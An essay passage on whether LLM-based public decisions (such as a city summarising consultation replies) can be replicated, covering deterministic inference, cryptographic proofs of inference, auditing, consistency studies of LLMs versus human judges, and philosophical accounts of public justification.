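Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, point out that nobody had formally defined what such a mode should guarantee, and propose a definition. For a fixed model and a fixed installation, the system is deterministic if any two requests with the same prompt and initial sampler state get bitwise identical scores for every possible next token, and the same chosen token, at each position both runs reach. This must hold however the server groups and schedules the requests. If one run stops earlier, its output must match the beginning of the longer one.

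Requiring identical scores is stricter than requiring identical text, because scores can differ in a late digit without changing which token comes first. Qin and colleagues tested whether scores stayed identical under four conditions that change all the time on a busy server. They varied the batch and the size of the chunks in which the server read a long prompt, compared the scores a model computed while writing a text with those it computed when reading the finished text, and let the server reuse stored results from an earlier request that began in the same way. This gave 784 comparisons for each model and setting, and the table shows how many matched. Where it gives two numbers, the researchers tried two different programs for the part of the model that relates tokens to one another.

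| Software and mode | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM, ordinary | 282 | 78 |
| vLLM, batch-invariant | 784 and 784 | 209 and 447 |
| SGLang, ordinary | 269 | 130 |
| SGLang, deterministic | 784 and 402 | 291 and 338 |
| Vosti | 784 | 784 |

A city that used vLLM's batch-invariant mode would have passed every test with Llama but failed many with Gemma, and it could not have predicted this from the setting's name. Nearly all of SGLang's 402 failures came from the comparison between writing and reading, where only 3 of 384 scores matched. Auditors would run into this problem because the quickest way to check the city's summary is to have the model read it, which is much faster than having it write one.

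Vosti is the researchers' own software for running LLMs. Its results matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven Llama and Gemma models, the largest with 31 billion parameters. The researchers also used proof-checking software to show that scheduling and the reuse of stored results cannot change the scores, assuming the chip and its compiler behave as expected. The guarantee applies to one installation, not to a different chip or compiler version. It also doesn't guarantee quality, because, as Qin and colleagues note, software that returned the same meaningless token every time would count as deterministic.

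### What repeatability costs

*LLM-42*, a paper by Microsoft researchers and a colleague at the University of Washington, argues that the usual remedy, adding numbers in the same order whatever the load, slows computation too much and requires engineers to write and maintain a second set of operations. In one test, the matrix multiplication that Thinking Machines published reached 194 trillion operations a second, against 527 trillion for the standard version. The paper also reports that a server produced 24 to 36% fewer tokens a second with SGLang's deterministic mode switched on.

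Their other objection is that one user's request for a repeatable answer slows down everyone else's. A server handling 11 ordinary requests at once produced 931 tokens a second. When one of the 11 needed a repeatable answer, SGLang moved the whole batch to the slower operations, and the rate fell to 415. LLM-42 instead generates text in the ordinary fast way, then recomputes the tokens for that one request in fixed-size blocks and discards any that differ. The same server produced 911 tokens a second with LLM-42.

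Newer methods have reduced the slowdown further. In *BlockLock*, Qi, Reviriego and colleagues (2026) give the protected request a fixed place in a batch of fixed shape, so the chip adds its numbers in the same order whatever the other requests contain. One version took 0.5 to 0.8% longer than ordinary batching, provided the hardware, software, number format and batch size stayed the same. Vosti generated text 1.4 to 3.2 times as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant mode but was still slower than the ordinary modes. Cankaya suggests recording the batch size, which adds almost no overhead while the model is running and leaves the work to whoever repeats the run.

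These slowdowns matter much less to a planning office than to a company that answers millions of people a day. Even if PlanAI had spent all 16 minutes of its first trial running the model, a 24 to 36% loss of speed would have increased its time to between 21 and 25 minutes, compared with 18.5 hours for the staff.

### Secret weights, retired models and missing machines

All of this work assumes that the person repeating the computation has the weights. Companies that sell access to hosted models usually keep the weights secret. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) adds that their customers also lack the hidden instructions that come before their prompt, the model's hidden reasoning and the seed. They cannot be sure which model answered. A provider could save money by sending some requests to a smaller model, compressing the weights further or shortening the reasoning, and if it did so only occasionally,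 customers could not tell from the text. When the shopkeeper's city uses a hosted model, the official is in much the same position as she is.

Faster or more exact software would not change this, because the company has chosen to keep the weights to itself. The obstacle becomes permanent for outsiders when the company retires the model. After Google shut down Gemini 2.0 Flash, nobody outside the company could rerun a summary the model had written, even if the city had kept careful records. Only the company can keep the old weights for auditors. If the city uses an open-weight model instead, it can store its own copy.

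Even when a model's weights are open, most residents don't have a machine that can run it. Moonshot AI's *deploy guidance* gives an example setup for Kimi K2.6 on a server with eight H200 processors, which have 141 gigabytes of memory each. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* lists 2.8 trillion parameters for its newer, larger model, which uses 104 billion of them for each token. *Kimi-K3 on 16× H200 141GB* describes how one user got that model running. The weights took up about 103 gigabytes on each of 16 processors, or more than 1.6 terabytes in all, and one of the two programs the user tried failed because of a memory bug. A resident could rent such machines by the hour, as Cankaya did with smaller ones, but would need the money to rent them and the skill to set them up.

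Privacy may also be an obstacle to replication. People who write to a council about a street sometimes mention an illness or a failing business, and the council may have no right to publish their letters. Nobody can repeat the run without the exact text of every letter. The council could publish the letters with names and private details removed, but this would change the prompt.

### Having someone else repeat it

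An audit office could often overcome these obstacles for the residents. It could rent the machines, read the letters in confidence and, if the company agreed, use secret weights on the company's premises. It would then run the same prompt under the same conditions and compare its summary with the city's. If the two were identical, it could report that the city had used the model it named and had not altered the result.

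If residents do not trust one auditor, they can ask two, for example one chosen by the council and one by the shopkeepers' association. If the two get different results from a deterministic computation, a referee can settle the matter without repeating all of it. The referee asks both for their intermediate results halfway through. If these agree, the error is in the second half; otherwise it is in the first. The referee then halves the disputed part in the same way, and after about 45 rounds a dispute over 3.2 × 10¹³ operations is down to a single operation, which the shopkeeper could check by hand. This method, called refereed delegation, works only if at least one of the two auditors is honest and both have the weights.

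When the conditions do not match exactly, an auditor can use a statistical test instead. The auditor gives the model the original prompt and the official's summary, then checks whether each token was the model's top choice or scored almost as high. An honest summary differs from the model's top choices only at a few tokens, where two scores were almost equal. A summary written by a smaller model would differ much more often. Because the test tolerates rounding differences, it can miss cheating where it may matter most. If the scores for "support" and "oppose" were almost equal, an official could swap the words and the auditor would attribute the difference to rounding.

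Other methods have the provider record the values inside the model as it runs, and then check a small sample of them. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) tested one on Llama-2-7B. Locking the record against later changes took about 6 milliseconds and checking the sample took about 12, while a full cryptographic proof for the same model took 388 seconds to produce. The method is faster because part of its guarantee depends on an assumption, roughly that the sampled values will look different if the provider has tampered with the computation.

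### Checking without repeating

Cryptographic proofs rely on checking a calculation with much less work than doing it takes. Suppose an official claims that multiplying table A by table B gives table C, where each table has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns. Redoing the calculation in the usual way takes a billion multiplications. A checker can instead pick a random column r of 1,000 numbers and test whether A(Br) equals Cr, which takes only three million. If any entry in C is wrong, and the random numbers come from a large enough range, the two sides will almost certainly differ. An LLM mostly multiplies tables like these, and proof systems extend the idea to its entire computation, including the choice of each token.

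The company first publishes a commitment to its model's weights, a short code that fixes the weights without revealing them. It then attaches to each output a proof that the committed weights and the stated prompt produced it. If the proof is zero-knowledge, the checker learns nothing else about the weights. Anyone can check the proof years later without having the model, even after the company has retired it, as long as somebody made the proof while the model was still available.

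Until recently such proofs were practical only for small models. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) proved a run of Qwen2.5-32B on 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds with one graphics processor, at a cost of 6.4 cents. Solberg also describes FlashProve, a zero-knowledge system from the AI company Anthropic that can prove about 111 tokens a second for Llama 4 Maverick, a model with about 400 billion parameters that uses 16 billion for each token. Maverick is still less than half the size of Kimi K2.6. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) compares the published systems and finds proving times between about 0.02 and 0.9 seconds per token. Proving takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model with Sable, and up to about 1,000 times as long with some other systems.

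A city could afford these proofs at Solberg's prices. The two million tokens of residents' replies would fill about 490 runs of 4,096 tokens. Proving them all would take one processor about 12.5 hours and cost roughly $31, plus a little for combining the partial summaries. The proofs would total about 69 gigabytes, and a single core of an ordinary processor could check them in under three hours. The shopkeeper could do this on her own computer, although she would have to trust whoever wrote the checking program.

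She would also need to know what the proof covers. Sable works with whole numbers, so it proves the output of a modified version of the model, whose top-ranked token matches the original's at 86.3% of positions. The city would have to use that version from the start. Sable's proofs are also not zero-knowledge, so each one reveals a little about the weights. This does no harm if the model is open-weight, but about 20,000 proofs would expose secret weights. FlashProve keeps the weights hidden, but its standard proof covers only one token, the one that the model ranks first after the text so far, and does not check random sampling.

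Some researchers save time by proving only random samples of the computation. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) does this layer by layer and reports one run with a 70-billion-parameter model. Song's system, FlashProve-Next, checks samples of what the provider's normal software computed, so the provider does not need a modified model. It is designed to catch companies that save money by running a cheaper model than the one they advertise, and at its default settings it would accept a response in which just under half the tokens broke the rules. That may be good enough for a customer who wants the model she paid for, but it would not protect against an official who changes one word. A proof covering 100 randomly chosen tokens of a 650-token summary would miss a single altered token about 85% of the time.

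### Which version of the premise survives

Grossi's claim is false as he states it. An LLM with a trillion parameters does too much computation to repeat with pencil and paper, but a university or an audit office with suitable machines could repeat it, in many cases to the last bit, if the city used an open-weight model and kept the right records. Two narrower claims are more defensible. Outsiders cannot replicate the output of a hosted model while the company keeps its weights secret. And most residents could not *easily* replicate the output of a very large open-weight model, because they lack the machines and the skill.

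A city can avoid the first problem by choosing a different model. The second grows with the model's size. The weights of Qwen3-4B take up about 8 gigabytes at two bytes each, which fits on many laptops, while those of Kimi K3 filled most of the memory of 16 specialised processors. If Grossi means that every citizen must be able to repeat the computation herself, the largest models fail his test even when their weights are public, but they can pass if he would accept an auditor she trusts doing it for her.

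## Are LLM decisions less consistent than human ones?

An agency that uses a hosted model in the ordinary way cannot count on the same input producing the same output, so two applicants in the same position may get different answers. They might also get different answers from two caseworkers, or from the same caseworker on different days. If people are just as inconsistent, it is hard to see why the LLM's inconsistency should count against it, unless it causes a different kind of harm.

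### Measuring stability

*LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025) defines a model's stability on a question as the share of repeated runs that give the most common answer. If a model is run 20 times on a dispute between a landlord and a tenant and favours the tenant 14 times, its stability on that question is 14/20, or 70%. With only two possible answers, stability can't fall below 50%.

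Suppose two tenants have identical cases, and the model decides each case once. The chance that the first wins and the second loses is 0.7 × 0.3, or 21%, and the chance of the reverse is the same. They therefore get different results 42% of the time. If the stability were 95%, they would get different results 9.5% of the time.

A test with too few runs can miss instability. A model that gives the less common answer once in 100 runs will give the same answer every time in about 82% of 20-run tests. With only three runs, even the tenant's case would look unanimous 37% of the time. Small tests can also exaggerate instability. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026) looked for borderline requests and found 65 that a DeepSeek model approved in one, two or three runs out of four. After 34 more runs of each, only 24 of the 65 still had an approval rate between 25% and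 75%.

An agency can reduce the variation by running the model several times and taking the majority answer. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that, in its tests, the majority needed 11 runs on average to match the verdict of 50 runs with 95% probability. With 11 runs, the majority would favour the tenant about 92% of the time, so two tenants with identical cases would get different results about 14% of the time instead of 42%.

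### Split appeals and homeless households

Blair-Stanek and Van Durme took their 500 questions from US federal appeals that three-judge panels had decided two to one. An OpenAI model condensed each case into three paragraphs of facts and one paragraph of argument for each side, and changed the names so that other models would be less likely to recognise the case. Three models from 2024 then answered every question 20 times at temperature zero. Claude 3.5 gave both answers at least once on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4%. A legal expert read pairs of contradictory answers and found no unsound analysis in any of them, although the two answers gave different weight to the same arguments.

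These percentages make the models look less consistent than they were, because a question counted as unstable if even one run out of 20 gave a different answer. Even if every unstable question had split ten to ten, two runs would have agreed on at least 94% of the questions for Claude, 77% for GPT-4o and 73% for Gemini. Two judges picked at random from one of these panels agree only a third of the time. But the researchers chose these cases because a judge had dissented, so the comparison does not show that the models were more consistent than judges. The models were also of little use as judges, because they sided with the court's majority in only 46% to 54% of runs, about as often as they would have by chance.

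Later in 2025, *Street-Level AI* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2025) reported more worrying figures from a study of homelessness services. Caseworkers in St. Louis ask households a long list of questions, and the answers help decide who gets scarce housing first. The researchers gave the answers to two small models, which repeatedly chose between two households, and software combined these choices into a ranking of all the households. They then ran the whole procedure again and compared each model's two rankings using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and around 0 for unrelated ones. Depending on the group of households, the correlation was between 0.13 and 0.25 for Llama 3 8B and between 0.03 and 0.48 for DeepSeek 7B, so a household near the top of one ranking could be almost anywhere in the other.

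Part of the difference may have come from the procedure, which compares only a random 40% of all possible pairs. In a separate test, eight other models, most of them larger, chose between the same ten pairs of households ten times, and their choices hardly changed from run to run.

The researchers returned to the same households in Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), *Can LLMs Rank?*, with very different results. This time they measured agreement with Kendall's τ:

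τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

For Llama 3 8B, τ was between 0.88 and 0.92, so 94 to 96% of pairs were in the same order in both lists. The model was the same, but the researchers had rewritten the prompt to make the model's choices more consistent. The new prompt defined vulnerability, asked for a short reason and allowed ties, and they ran the model at a temperature of 0.1. They did not test which change mattered most. The low correlations of 2025 therefore can't be attributed to the model alone.

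The second study also measured a kind of inconsistency that repeated runs do not reveal. A model may rate household A as more vulnerable than B, B as more vulnerable than C, and C as more vulnerable than A. Such cycles occurred in roughly 2 to 5% of groups of three households. Among families and young people, the model with the most stable rankings, Qwen2.5-7B, also produced the most cycles. A ranked list cannot preserve all three comparisons in a cycle, so a family may get a lower place because of how the software combines them, and it may get the same low place every time.

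### Repeated runs in 2026

Recent models can be very consistent when a clear rule settles the case. *The Paradox of Robustness* (2026) tested eight models on five immigration rules, such as the requirement to apply for asylum within 365 days of arrival. The models decided each case 20 times, with and without an emotional story that was irrelevant to the rule. The stories changed the rate of favourable decisions by 0.8 percentage points overall, and had no effect on the rate for six of the eight models. The models ran at a temperature of 0.7, which allows a lot of random variation in their outputs.

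More complicated rules can produce answers that are stable but wrong. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested eligibility rules whose exceptions had their own exceptions. One applicant, a 59-year-old veteran, was eligible, but Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected the case in all three runs. GPT-5-mini was right in one of three runs, and GPT-5.4 in all three. The two Claude models were as stable as GPT-5.4 and more stable than GPT-5-mini, even though they were wrong every time. Several of the paper's results also changed when the researchers repeated the tests six weeks later with the same prompts.

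Ratings on a scale vary too, but often only slightly. In *CFOs Meet LLMs*, Graham, Harvey and Jha (2026) had GPT-5.4 play chief financial officers and rate their optimism about the economy from 0 to 100. The model produced each of 6,075 ratings three times, and the standard deviation across the three runs averaged about 2.2 points. This is small for a survey, but it could matter if people had to score above a pass mark to receive a benefit. If scores varied by the same amount and followed a bell curve, someone whose average score was one point above the mark would fall below it in about a third of runs.

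On questions that call for judgment, consistency varies widely between models. Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, asked eight models whether an argument from an online debate would change the original poster's mind. GPT-5.5 gave the same answer in all three runs for 89.8% of the arguments, which was less often than the older and cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (94.5%) but more often than MiniMax-M2.5 (58.5%).

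Most other measurements come from researchers who use LLMs to grade the answers of other LLMs. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) reports at least 95.5% agreement over five runs at temperature zero for each of 12 models. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) reports that all ten runs of Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed on 80% of the 50 items tested. These high figures may not apply to services that no longer let users set the temperature. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) cites earlier studies in which a model repeated its verdict more than 95% of the time at temperature zero, but as little as 70% at temperature 1.

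### Rerunning and rewording

Studies of consistency often mix the variation that occurs when nothing changes with the variation caused by changing the wording. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026) separates them. GPT-4.1 compared two models' answers to 500 prompts and judged whether the first model had won, lost or tied on each. When Yorke repeated the test unchanged, at temperature zero, the verdict was different for 21.2% of the prompts. The overall score moved by only about one point in 100, because changes in one direction nearly cancelled changes in the other.

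She then told the model to put accuracy first. The outcomes differed from those under the original instructions on 26.9% of prompts, but most of these differences would have occurred without the new wording. Rerunning the model changed 21.2% of outcomes under the original instructions and 19.3% under the new ones, an average of about 20.2%. Subtracting this average from 26.9% leaves 6.7 percentage points due to the new wording. Across all the instructions she tried, the same subtraction left between 3.8 and 35 points.

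The model's verdicts were most repeatable when it had to give them without reasoning first, with reruns changing only 2 to 7% of outcomes. But these verdicts often differed from the ones it gave after reasoning, mainly because it declared far more ties when it didn't reason. An agency could therefore make its model's verdicts more repeatable by asking for them without reasoning, but this could also change who wins.

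In Yorke's test, the unstable outcomes were mostly close calls. Rerunning the original instructions changed 43% of outcomes where the two answers had tied, but only 4 to 6% where one was clearly better. The same probably holds for public decisions. If so, chance matters most for people whose claims are neither clearly good nor clearly bad.

Exact repeatability would remove variation between identical runs, but not variation caused by wording. *Silicon Formalism* (2026) reviews research in which slight changes in phrasing led to markedly different answers to legal questions. Two tenants with the same case will rarely describe it in the same words, so even a perfectly repeatable model may treat them differently, and rerunning the decisions would not reveal the problem.

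### How much people differ

The best-known evidence of human inconsistency in public decisions comes from US asylum cases. In *Refugee Roulette* (2007), the law professors Jaya Ramji-Nogales, Andrew Schoenholtz and Philip Schrag compared how often immigration judges granted asylum. In Miami, one judge granted it to 5% of Colombian applicants and another to 88%. They concluded that in many cases the most important moment was when a clerk assigned the case to a judge.

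*Measuring Public Institutions and their Agents* (Auerbach and Sobel, 2026) points out that such figures do not show how often two judges would disagree about the same person. Two judges who each grant half of their cases might agree on every case or on none. The judges may also have heard different kinds of cases. For applications filed between 2007 and 2014, Auerbach and Sobel compared each judge only with others who could have received the same case. They estimate that two judges would have reached the same result in about 78% of cases, assuming that the evidence missing from the records influenced judges about as much as the evidence in them. Without that assumption, the figure could be anywhere from 63% to 88%.

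Two runs of an LLM would agree as often as two judges do if its stability were about 87% on every case. But judges can agree often because they refuse almost everyone. In Atlanta, where fewer than 2% of applications succeeded, Auerbach and Sobel estimate agreement above 87%. They also count withdrawn and abandoned applications as "not granted", so some of the agreement comes from cases where no judge ruled on the claim.

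In *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein gathered similar evidence from many professions. In one study they describe, 208 federal judges considered 16 invented criminal cases and were unanimous in only three about whether to send the defendant to prison. At an insurance company, two underwriters who priced the same risk typically differed by 55%, whereas the managers had expected about 10%.

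The book distinguishes three sources of such differences. One judge may be harsher than another overall. Of two judges who are equally harsh on average, one may be harsher on drug crimes, for example, and the other on fraud. And a judge may decide the same case differently on another occasion because of mood, tiredness or the case that came before it. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein call this last source "occasion noise".

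Rerunning an LLM measures only something like occasion noise, whereas comparing different judges measures all three sources of noise at once. Comparing the gap between two judges in Miami with the gap between two runs of GPT-5.4 is therefore misleading. A better match for the reruns would be the same judge deciding the same case twice, but researchers can rarely arrange this because judges remember their cases. Such a test is easier with wine, and *Noise* cites a competition in which experts unknowingly tasted the same wines twice and gave the same score only 18% of the time.

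The closest equivalent to disagreement between two judges is disagreement between two different models. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026) compares the marks that three trained examiners and 26 LLMs gave the same 15 answers from Thailand's bar examination under the same official rules. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when everyone agrees and 0 when they agree no more than by chance. Alpha was 0.36 for the three examiners and 0.77 for three leading models.

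On ten of the answers, the examiners agreed with one another as much as the models did with one another. The whole difference came from five answers to one question, where the rules did not specify how to mark an answer that reached the correct conclusion but left out an important section of the law. Two examiners gave some of these answers 6 to 8 points out of 10, and the third gave them 1 or 2. Of the 26 models, 22 marked in or near the range of the two more generous examiners, and none consistently marked like the stricter one. The exact figures are not reliable with so few answers and examiners, but the models agreed more because they shared a tendency to mark generously on a question that trained lawyers regarded as open.

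LLMs are thus not clearly less consistent than people. Good models rarely change their answers when the rules are clear. They vary on close cases, but so do judges, and much of the evidence on people suggests that they are less consistent than LLMs.

### Is it a double standard?

John Zerilli and colleagues argued in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019) that people often expect more transparency from algorithms than human decision-makers could provide. Nobody can inspect a judge's brain, and the reasons in her written judgment may not be her actual ones. The paper is about explanations, but the same objection applies to replication. If a decision is legitimate only when others can repeat the process behind it, no jury's verdict has ever been legitimate. The planning officers who would otherwise read the 20,000 letters about the shopping street could not meet that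 standard either.

Grossi has a partial answer to the objection that people are inconsistent too, because he compares LLMs with simpler algorithms rather than with officials. If a city could count votes instead, human inconsistency doesn't justify using an LLM. But the objection is a serious one when the realistic alternative is a team of tired officers with 18 hours of reading ahead of them.

People also do not accept human judges openly deciding cases by chance. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme cite James Shull, a Virginia judge who was removed from office by the state's supreme court after he tossed a coin to settle a child custody dispute. Judges surely let irrelevant things sway them, but they are supposed to resist this, and the public can complain when it notices that they haven't. If an agency knows that a second run would reverse its model's decision 42% of the time in cases like the tenant's,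 and still runs the model only once, it is acting more like Shull than like a judge who is in a bad mood without realising it.

In *Algorithmic and Human Decision Making* (2022), Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh defend the double standard. They argue that in some kinds of situation, algorithms should meet a higher standard of transparency than people, and they apply this to driverless cars. One reason to agree is that engineers can find a fault in a program and correct it in every copy. Asking for more detail about a program can therefore lead to a repair, whereas more detail about a judge's neurons would not help anyone improve her decisions.

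Lazar and Manuali give three further reasons for not treating a model like one more official: accountability, scale, and errors that do not cancel out. A judge signs her decision, may have to defend it, and can lose her job, whereas a model has no job to lose. An official who relies on the model can lose their job, but cannot explain why it gave one answer rather than another, and so can say little in their defence except that they trusted it. Scale matters because an unusually harsh judge hears only some of the cases, while a government could send every case in the country to the same model.

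Suppose 4,000 of the 20,000 replies to the consultation on the shopping street are hesitant, and 20 officers read 200 of these each. If ten officers tend to read hesitation as support and the other ten read it as opposition, their errors roughly cancel in the total. If one LLM reads all the replies and treats hesitation as support, it wrongly adds 4,000 supporters. The LLM might be more consistent than the officers on every letter and still give the council a much less accurate picture of respondents' views.

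Using several models would help less than it seems, because different models often make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) looked at 84 cases in which a specialised grading model had been confident and wrong. General-purpose LLMs repeated its mistake in 242 of 252 verdicts, or 96%. If their errors had been unrelated to the grading model's, the figure would have been about 50%.

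### One arbitrary rule, applied everywhere

In *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022), Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman argue that an arbitrary decision by an algorithm is not in itself a serious moral wrong, but can become one at scale. An applicant whom one employer turns down for a silly reason can apply elsewhere. But if many institutions use the same algorithm, or different ones built from the same data, that reason can shut her out of a range of opportunities.

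Suppose five agencies offer help with housing and each wrongly rejects 10% of eligible applicants. If their mistakes are unrelated, the chance that all five reject a given eligible person is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. If all five use one model that always gives the same answer to the same application, the chance is 10%. If 10,000 eligible people apply to every agency, the shared model would leave 1,000 of them with no help, while unrelated mistakes would probably leave no one without it. Both cases produce 5,000 wrong decisions out of 50,000, but with the shared model they all affect the same 1,000 people.

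Exact replicability can leave an eligible applicant worse off. If a model approves her in 70% of runs, she has a 97% chance of at least one approval in three attempts. If engineers remove all the randomness and the fixed answer is "reject", she will be rejected however often she applies. Either of the two Claude models would reject the 59-year-old veteran in *Confidently Wrong* every time, and an auditor who repeated the computation would get the same result. In the paper's main tests, no model approved an ineligible applicant, so all the errors went against applicants.

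Creel and Hellman suggest adding randomness to break up such patterns of exclusion, which seems to conflict with a demand for replicability. Public seeds would allow both randomness and replicability, because each agency could use its own seed and others could still reproduce the results afterwards. But randomness helps only if the model sometimes gets the case right, and it would not have helped the veteran. Running a perfectly replicable model again would only repeat the rejection, so an applicant in that position needs an appeal to a person, or at least to a system that does not share the model's mistakes.

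## Must citizens be able to replicate a computation before it can be justified to them?

Getting the same rejection again would not give the veteran a reason to accept it. But Grossi claims only that replication is necessary for officials to justify a computation to a user, not that it is enough. Whether replication is necessary depends partly on what the user is asking for.

### Four different requests

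When the shopkeeper asks how the LLM got from 20,000 replies to "most residents support the closure", she might want to rerun the computation and see whether the same two pages come out. She might want to check that the city used the replies, prompt and model it named. She might want to understand why those replies led to that conclusion. Or she might want a good reason to accept the conclusion as a basis for closing her street.

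An official can often meet one of these requests without meeting the others. A rerun that gives identical text verifies the city's account, but a cryptographic proof also verifies it, without a rerun. Neither explains why the model wrote "most" instead of "about half". People also accept results that nobody understands if they have other evidence for them. For example, doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before pharmacologists worked out in 1971 how it relieves pain.

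Rerunning a computation is especially good at catching accidental errors. At an election in Schaerbeek, Belgium, in 2003, a voting computer gave a candidate an impossibly high total, so officials ran the count again and got a figure exactly 4,096 votes lower. Nobody found a fault in the program. The most likely explanation is that the thirteenth binary digit of the stored count, which is worth 2¹², or 4,096, flipped from 0 to 1, perhaps because a cosmic ray hit the machine's memory.

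In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, Creel describes how cosmic rays corrupt data from balloon-borne telescopes in the same way. To find such an error, scientists must know what happened during a particular run on a particular machine, which Creel calls run transparency. She distinguishes it from functional transparency, which means knowing the rule that turns inputs into outputs, and structural transparency, which means knowing how the code carries out that rule. She argues that someone with the input and the weights could trace a neural network's classification of a picture neuron by neuron and still not know why it succeeded or how much each neuron contributed. Similarly, if the shopkeeper reran the city's prompt, she would have the two pages again but no better idea of where "most" came from.

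### What philosophers ask officials to provide

One argument for Grossi's premise starts from John Rawls's view that people with political power must justify its use to those it binds. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), he argued that citizens who disagree about religion and morality may coerce one another only on terms that all of them could reasonably endorse. On basic questions, they should appeal to shared values, facts open to everyone, and undisputed scientific findings. He also wanted the justification to be public, so that any citizen could find out what principles her institutions follow and why.

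Rawls wanted principles and the reasons for them to be public, but he let officials rely on science that few citizens could repeat, as a court does when it convicts someone on a DNA match. He ruled out reasons that only believers in some disputed doctrine could accept. His view therefore doesn't seem to forbid a council from relying on a computation that only its own contractor can check, even though citizens must take the result on trust.

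Binns (2017), in *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason*, applies this idea to software. If a bank refuses someone a loan because of an automated score, for example, he argues that it should be able to account for the score by factual and moral standards that all reasonable people could accept. The bank might describe where its data came from, how often the system errs in each direction, and why it chose its cutoff. None of this would let the customer recompute her score. Binns adds that a system's purpose sometimes matters more than its mechanism. People may care more about whether a search engine favours popular or authentic pages than about how it finds them. But if the bank can say only that a neural network produced the score, he thinks people may decide that it has failed to justify the refusal.

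Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, is closer to Grossi. He argues that officials use high-stakes power legitimately only if a reasonably competent citizen can determine that they are using it legitimately and have the authority to do so. They owe their explanations mainly to the political community, so everyone has a complaint against a secret procedure, even if it happened to treat the applicant correctly. Officials don't have to explain every decision as they make it, but they must be able to explain it on request, and sometimes an explanation of the whole system is enough.

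Lazar says that citizens do not need a detailed technical account of how an AI model works. In his view, they need to know what rules and evidence went into the decision, who was responsible, and who gave them the authority. They also need to know whether the system treats like cases alike, and whether a trivial change in the input would have reversed the decision. Investigators can answer some of these questions from documents. For others, they have to run the system again with something changed, such as the applicant's race. If the model often changes its answer between identical runs, investigators would learn almost nothing from a single pair of runs. They would need many runs, or a model that always gives the same answer to the same input. Lazar doesn't ask for replication, but some of what he asks for depends on being able to run the model again.

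In *The Right to Explanation*, Kate Vredenburgh (2022) argues that people need to influence rules before officials adopt them, plan their lives around the rules in force, and challenge mistakes. She concludes that institutions people cannot avoid have a duty to tell them the rule, the main reasons for it, and what generally causes the outcomes it rewards, such as what makes borrowers likely to repay. These explanations can be fairly general, and experts could help provide them free of charge. She asks only for functional transparency, one of Creel's three kinds.

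For very complex models, Vredenburgh would let an institution keep the model and explain its decisions with a simpler set of rules that gives similar results. This is inexpensive, but if the simple rules agree with the model on 95% of 10,000 applications, the other 500 applicants receive an explanation that implies the opposite of the decision they got. Many of them will probably have unusual circumstances, which is when people most need an explanation. Vredenburgh herself says false explanations are useless or harmful.

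General explanations also do little to reveal the reasoning behind a particular decision. Abiri (2024) concedes this about published principles in *Public Constitutional AI*, which proposes that citizens help write the principles on which companies train their models. *No right to an explanation* disagrees with Vredenburgh and denies that people have a right to an explanation in most cases, including on grounds of public reason. This dispute is about whether people can demand reasons, and what kind. Rawls, Binns, Lazar and Vredenburgh all want citizens to have reasons, but none of them requires that anyone be able to repeat the computation.

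### Sums that anyone can repeat

In 2009, Washington, D.C. introduced IMPACT, a system that scored teachers and helped the city decide whom to dismiss. The model was complex and belonged to a private company, and teachers who lost their jobs could find nobody to explain why. Vredenburgh quotes Sarah Bax, a mathematics teacher, who asked how officials could justify evaluating people by a measure they could not explain. Her question would have been just as valid if the company had recomputed every score and got exactly the same results.

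Even a public calculation that is easy to repeat may not justify a decision. In its Robodebt scheme, the Australian government spread each person's annual income evenly over the year's 26 fortnights to identify people who had been overpaid benefits. Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits in the second half. Averaging gives her an income of A$1,000 in every fortnight, so she appears to have been overpaid, even though she earned nothing while on benefits. She could repeat the calculation and get the same answer, but that would not show that she had been overpaid.

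Vredenburgh uses Robodebt to argue that people can often hold officials to account if they know how decisions are generally made, even without the details of their own case. Someone who received a Robodebt notice could see what was wrong once she knew that the government had averaged her income, but replicating the sum would not have helped her. This is a problem for Grossi's definition of transparency as easy replication. A debt notice that showed only the division would meet that definition, even if it left out the reason for averaging, which the government could not defend.

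### A draw that nobody can repeat

These cases do not refute the claim that replication is necessary. A counterexample would be a process that people have good reason to accept even though nobody can repeat it. It need not involve a computer, because Grossi's definition covers processes in general, including computations.

Suppose the city wants 50 residents to advise it on the street and draws their names from a drum. A second draw would almost certainly produce a different group, but residents who were not drawn have no complaint, because a lottery keeps reasons out of the choice, including bad ones, as the political theorist Peter Stone explains in *The Luck of the Draw* (2011). The organisers cannot favour their friends. Residents can rely on this only if they know that the names really came from the drum, which they can verify by watching the draw or by trusting someone who did.

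Lazar describes a lottery that fails this test. A town decides to appoint 100 special constables to deal with litter, and a computer picks them at random, in secret, leaving no record. The next day one of them orders you to pick up rubbish. You can't tell whether the constable has any authority, and Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give the constables any. A witnessed draw and a published list would have solved the problem, even though nobody could have repeated the draw.

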